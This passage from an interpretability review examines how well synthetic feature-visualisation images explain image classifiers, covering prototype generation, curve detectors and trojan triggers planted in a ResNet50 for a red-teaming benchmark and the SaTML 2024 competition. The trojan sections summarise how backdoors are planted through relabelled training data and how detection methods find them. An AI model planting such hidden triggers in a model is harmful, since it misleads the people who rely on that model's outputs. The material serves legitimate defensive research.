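A more basic difficulty is that photographs also show things that merely occur alongside whatever causes the response. If an output responds only to birds, a picture that isolates the cause should show a bird without a branch. Most photographs of the class activate the units that respond to branches, but this picture would not, so it would score lower for omitting something irrelevant. Geirhos and colleagues give an example of the opposite error. If a unit responds to grass and every cow in the training data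 stands on grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check without revealing that the cow is irrelevant. As with FID, a randomly chosen photograph of the class would also score well.

An image can therefore be informative without following the usual path through the network. The bars of light that Hubel and Wiesel showed to a cat did not look like natural scenes either, but they revealed what a cell responded to. The low scores do weaken the inference from what appears in a synthetic image to how the network recognises photographs. A synthetic cat with prominent whiskers shows that whiskers can raise the cat output, but the network may recognise most real cats by other features.

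Geirhos and colleagues recommend combining synthetic images with dataset examples, and using the synthetic images to suggest explanations, not to confirm them. They also propose that differences in how networks process synthetic images and photographs could explain why photographs helped people more in the prediction experiments. This is plausible but untested, because those experiments mostly used channels inside the network, while the similarity check used only class outputs.

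### Images designed to resemble photographs inside the network

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, replied with a method that produces much higher similarity scores. It starts from an image for which the network gives every class about the same probability. It then changes the pixels directly to maximise a class output, while penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. At each step it can rescale the image by up to 30 per cent, rotate it by up to 180 degrees and shift it by up to half its width. These changes are much larger than those Olah and colleagues used.

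Tagade and Rumbelow tested the method on 11 random classes. They averaged the activations of 100 photographs for each class and calculated the Spearman correlation between that average and individual images. The table gives the mean over all layers.

| Image compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | Inception V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic image from Prototype Generation | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
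| Photograph of a different class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

On the scale from 0 to 1, these averages are about 1.4 for ResNet-18 and 1.6 for Inception V1. Tagade and Rumbelow also show images made with Olah and colleagues' method for three classes in ResNet-18. These images had correlations of 0.22, 0.31 and 0.33, lower than the average for photographs of entirely different classes.

The new synthetic images score higher than photographs but are not necessarily more natural. Averaging over 100 photographs removes much of what is peculiar to each one, such as where the animal stands. If features common to the class and the peculiarities of each photograph contributed equally to the variation in activations, the ordinary correlation between one photograph and the average of many would be about 0.71. An image with only the common features would reach 1, although no photograph looks like that. Geirhos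 and colleagues compared synthetic images with individual photographs, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

Tagade and Rumbelow also used the similarity score to design their method. They tried 125 combinations of random transformations on the goldfish class in ResNet-18 and kept the one with the highest score. The advantage held for other classes and for Inception V1. But because they chose the transformations by similarity score, a high score is weaker evidence that the method's images are good explanations.

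The same concern applies to two methods from earlier sections. Görgün and colleagues designed VITAL to match the features of photographs in selected layers, so similarity in those layers is expected. They found that matching only the first and last blocks of ResNet50 was enough to produce good pictures, so a fairer test could be to match those two blocks and measure similarity in the layers between them. The images in *Feature Accentuation* also produced natural patterns of activation, but they had the advantage of starting as photographs.

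A better test is whether the images lead to correct predictions. Tagade and Rumbelow's image for the "academic gown" output of ResNet-18 included a light-skinned face, while the face in the image for "mortarboard" was much fainter. They made two predictions and tested them on photographs from the internet:

- The network would recognise academic gowns more often on lighter-skinned people. It was correct for 72.5 per cent of the photographs of lighter-skinned people and 60 per cent of those of darker-skinned people.
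- The network would often mistake a mortarboard for an academic gown if a face was visible. It correctly identified 92.3 per cent of mortarboards without a face and 70.5 per cent of those with one. The average probability it gave to "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25.

The first difference is only suggestive, because its standard error would be about 9 points with 50 photographs in each group. The reported 72.5 per cent is impossible with exactly 50 photographs, so the number tested is unclear. The rise in the probability of "academic gown" is more informative, because the pictures suggested that specific error and Tagade and Rumbelow had excluded photographs that contained gowns. Still, photographs with and without faces may differ in other ways, such as how large the hat appears. Editing a face into or out of the same photograph would be a stronger test.

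### Curve detectors

A class label describes what an output should recognise, but not which visual features the output uses. Researchers have a more precise account of a family of curve-detecting units in Inception V1, each of which responds most strongly to curves at a particular angle. *Curve Detectors*, a 2020 article in the online journal Distill, used several kinds of evidence to establish what these units do.

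Maximising the activation of one of these units, which the article describes as "running it in reverse", produces a synthetic image of a curve. The curve itself therefore probably causes the unit to activate, rather than merely correlating with the cause. But the image shows only the input that activates the unit most, not how much the activation falls if the curve is tighter, shallower or a different colour.

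The researchers tested the units on drawn curves, varying one property at a time. The units responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and changes in colour, brightness or texture made little difference. This independence is hard to establish from an image synthesised by activation maximisation, because the image has to show the curve in some colour and texture, which a viewer may take to be part of what the unit detects.

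Photographs were the best evidence that the curve detectors had no second function. The researchers classified photographs from the dataset at different levels of activation, not just the highest. Those that weakly activated the units contained straight edges, angles and similar features, which partly match a curve. The article therefore concludes that the curve detectors are not polysemantic.

A simplified unit shows why an edge or an angle should produce a weak response. The unit adds the outputs of five small edge detectors placed along an arc, with preferred slopes of −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40 degrees. Each detector outputs 1 at its preferred slope, and its output falls steadily to 0 at 40 degrees from that slope.

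| Drawn line | Slopes at the five points | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Matching curve | −40, −20, 0, 20, 40 | 5 |
| Shallower curve | −20, −10, 0, 10, 20 | 3.5 |
| Angle between two straight lines | −30, −30, 30, 30, 30 | 3.25 |
| Straight horizontal line | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Curve bending the other way | 40, 20, 0, −20, −40 | 1 |

Activation maximisation would return only the first line of this table. A polysemantic unit that also responded to printed text with an activation of 3 could have exactly the same maximum, as we would expect from the theorems of Geirhos and colleagues. Testing the unit with drawn curves would not reveal the response to text either, unless the researcher also thought to draw text. Photographs that activate the unit moderately could reveal it without such a guess.

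Even a careful sample of photographs can miss a unit's rare second function. If one in 200 photographs at a given level of activation contains text, a random sample of 100 of them has about a 61 per cent chance of including no text.

The network's weights provided another kind of evidence. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers used the weights to work out how the network computes curves, then built an artificial network by hand using the same main ideas. On drawn curves, its units had similar activations to the originals across a range of radii and orientations. This shows that the proposed mechanism can produce much of the observed behaviour, but not that the two sets of units would agree on every photograph.

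Weights can also distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same responses. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* examines units that respond where a region of fine detail meets a smoother one. Tests with drawn stimuli showed that each unit responds most strongly to a limited range of orientations and that together the units cover the full circle. But the network could produce this selectivity in at least two ways, so the researchers examined the weights to find out which it used.

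For curve detectors, synthetic images, drawn stimuli, photographs and weights all supported the same description, which is good evidence that activation maximisation can correctly identify what a unit computes. But curves are a favourable case because they are simple shapes that are easy to draw and to vary systematically. It would be much harder to make similar stimuli for a unit that detects dogs' heads, and many more layers of weights would lie between that unit and the pixels.

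### Triggers planted in a network

Researchers can also create a known answer by training a network to behave in an unusual way. A *trojan* is a planted association between a particular feature, called the trigger, and an incorrect output. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 of them in a ResNet50 classifier by training it further on data that included some altered or relabelled images. They used three types of trigger:

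| Type of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Small picture placed in the image | A smiley face makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92 to 98% |
| Visual style applied to the whole image | An elephant-skin texture makes it answer "ice cream" | 82 to 100% |
| Object that occurs naturally in the photograph | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31 to 43% |

Some triggers worked in any image, and others only in images of one class. The changes reduced the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.9 percentage points, so a standard accuracy test would give little sign of them.

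### Why clean photographs do not reveal the triggers

If no photograph in a dataset contains the planted smiley face, the top images for "bullfrog" will show bullfrogs, however many photographs the researcher examines. The altered training images contain the triggers, but someone checking a network that another organisation trained may not have access to those images.

Natural objects are a partial exception, because forks appear in some ordinary photographs. Casper and colleagues relabelled the training images that clearly contained a natural trigger, about one in 1,500 for each trigger. At the same rate, about 33 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs would clearly show a fork. The fork trigger worked 30.8 per cent of the time, so the network would classify about ten of these as cicadas. The validation set also contains 50 photographs of real cicadas, which could easily produce the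 nine highest activations. The photographs that the network wrongly classifies as cicadas would therefore be more likely to reveal the fork than those with the highest activations.

A trigger can be hard to locate even in an image that contains it. Casper and colleagues gave such images to 16 *attribution methods*, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to an output. Most struggled to mark the trigger better than a simple edge detector, which does not use the network.

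### How often people identified the triggers

Casper and colleagues tested nine synthesis methods, which construct images or patches that produce a chosen output. Each method produced 100 results for each trigger, and participants saw the ten that best achieved the method's objective. They chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be correct 12.5 per cent of the time. A separate group of 100 people judged each method's results, and another group saw the results of all nine methods together.

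According to *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), people using the best method chose correctly 49 per cent of the time on average. If everyone who failed to recognise the trigger guessed at random, about 42 per cent of the answers came from recognising it. Combining all nine methods gave the highest average, but not by a statistically significant margin. No method succeeded on triggers based on visual style.

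The choice of prior, meaning how the search constructs the image, affected the results considerably even when the unit and the planted trigger were the same. Maximising the target class output in Fourier coordinates produced no convincing evidence of success, but maximising it with an image that a small network generates from pixel coordinates was among the best approaches. Visualising ten units in the previous layer that strongly influenced the target output was less effective than visualising the output itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a combination of units, and that individual units add distracting features.

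Several of the other successful methods searched a different domain from ordinary activation maximisation. They looked for a patch p that would change the network's answer when placed in many different photographs:

p* = argmax E[a(insert(p, x))], averaged over photographs x

Penalising resemblance to a class makes it easier to find a trigger that competes with the class's normal features. Suppose the cicada output equals 5c + 3t, where c is the share of the image that shows cicada features and t is the share that shows forks, which are the trigger. If c and t can add up to at most 1, the maximum is an image full of cicada features with no fork, because cicada features raise the output more than forks do. If the search penalises anything that resembles a cicada, the best remaining choice is the fork.

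Tagade and Rumbelow encountered this problem when they entered Prototype Generation in the 2024 competition. Maximising the class output tended to hide the planted trigger behind stronger features that the network had learned normally. They changed the objective to reduce this effect, but it still appeared in their results. A synthetic image can therefore correctly maximise the output without showing a cause that is important in practice.

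SNAFUE, one of the best methods in the original benchmark, combined optimisation with a search of natural images. It first synthesised patches that fooled the network, then found natural image patches that produced similar activations, and kept those that were most effective when pasted into photographs. The resulting images can show people recognisable objects in combinations that may not occur in any dataset, because both the patches and the photographs are natural. The method still needs the collection of natural patches to contain something close to the trigger.

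### The 2024 competition

The competition used the same 12 triggers and added four natural objects that the organisers kept secret. One entry, RFLA-Gen2, set a new record on the original benchmark with an image generator adjusted to produce patches that fool the network. Teams could use any means to identify the secret triggers, and these were their answers:

| Method | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
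|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Some wrong outputs may reflect ordinary features of the target class. The carrot made the network output "drum", which looks rather like a barrel, and the potted plant made it output "punching bag", which often appears with boxing gloves.

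TextCAVs identified all four triggers without synthesising an image. It used CLIP to convert words into directions in the altered network's activations. It then measured how quickly a class output would rise along each direction, and searched for concepts that affected the altered network but not an ordinary one. RFLA-Gen2 also used an ordinary network. This comparison helps greatly to separate the planted associations from everything else the network has learned, but a researcher looking for unknown faults may have no fault-free network for comparison.

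Four triggers are too few to rank the methods, and experts who could use any available method are not comparable to survey participants choosing among eight options. The competition did show that people can find planted objects without knowing in advance what they are. Style triggers remained difficult, either because current methods represent them badly or because people do not recognise a style outside its original image.

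The original benchmark had no group that saw ordinary dataset examples, so it did not directly measure how much synthesis improves on photographs. Casper and colleagues warn that networks tend to learn planted associations especially strongly, which could make them easier to find than real faults. They also deliberately chose triggers that most people would recognise. Geirhos and colleagues point out that someone who alters a network can make both its synthetic images and its dataset examples misleading.
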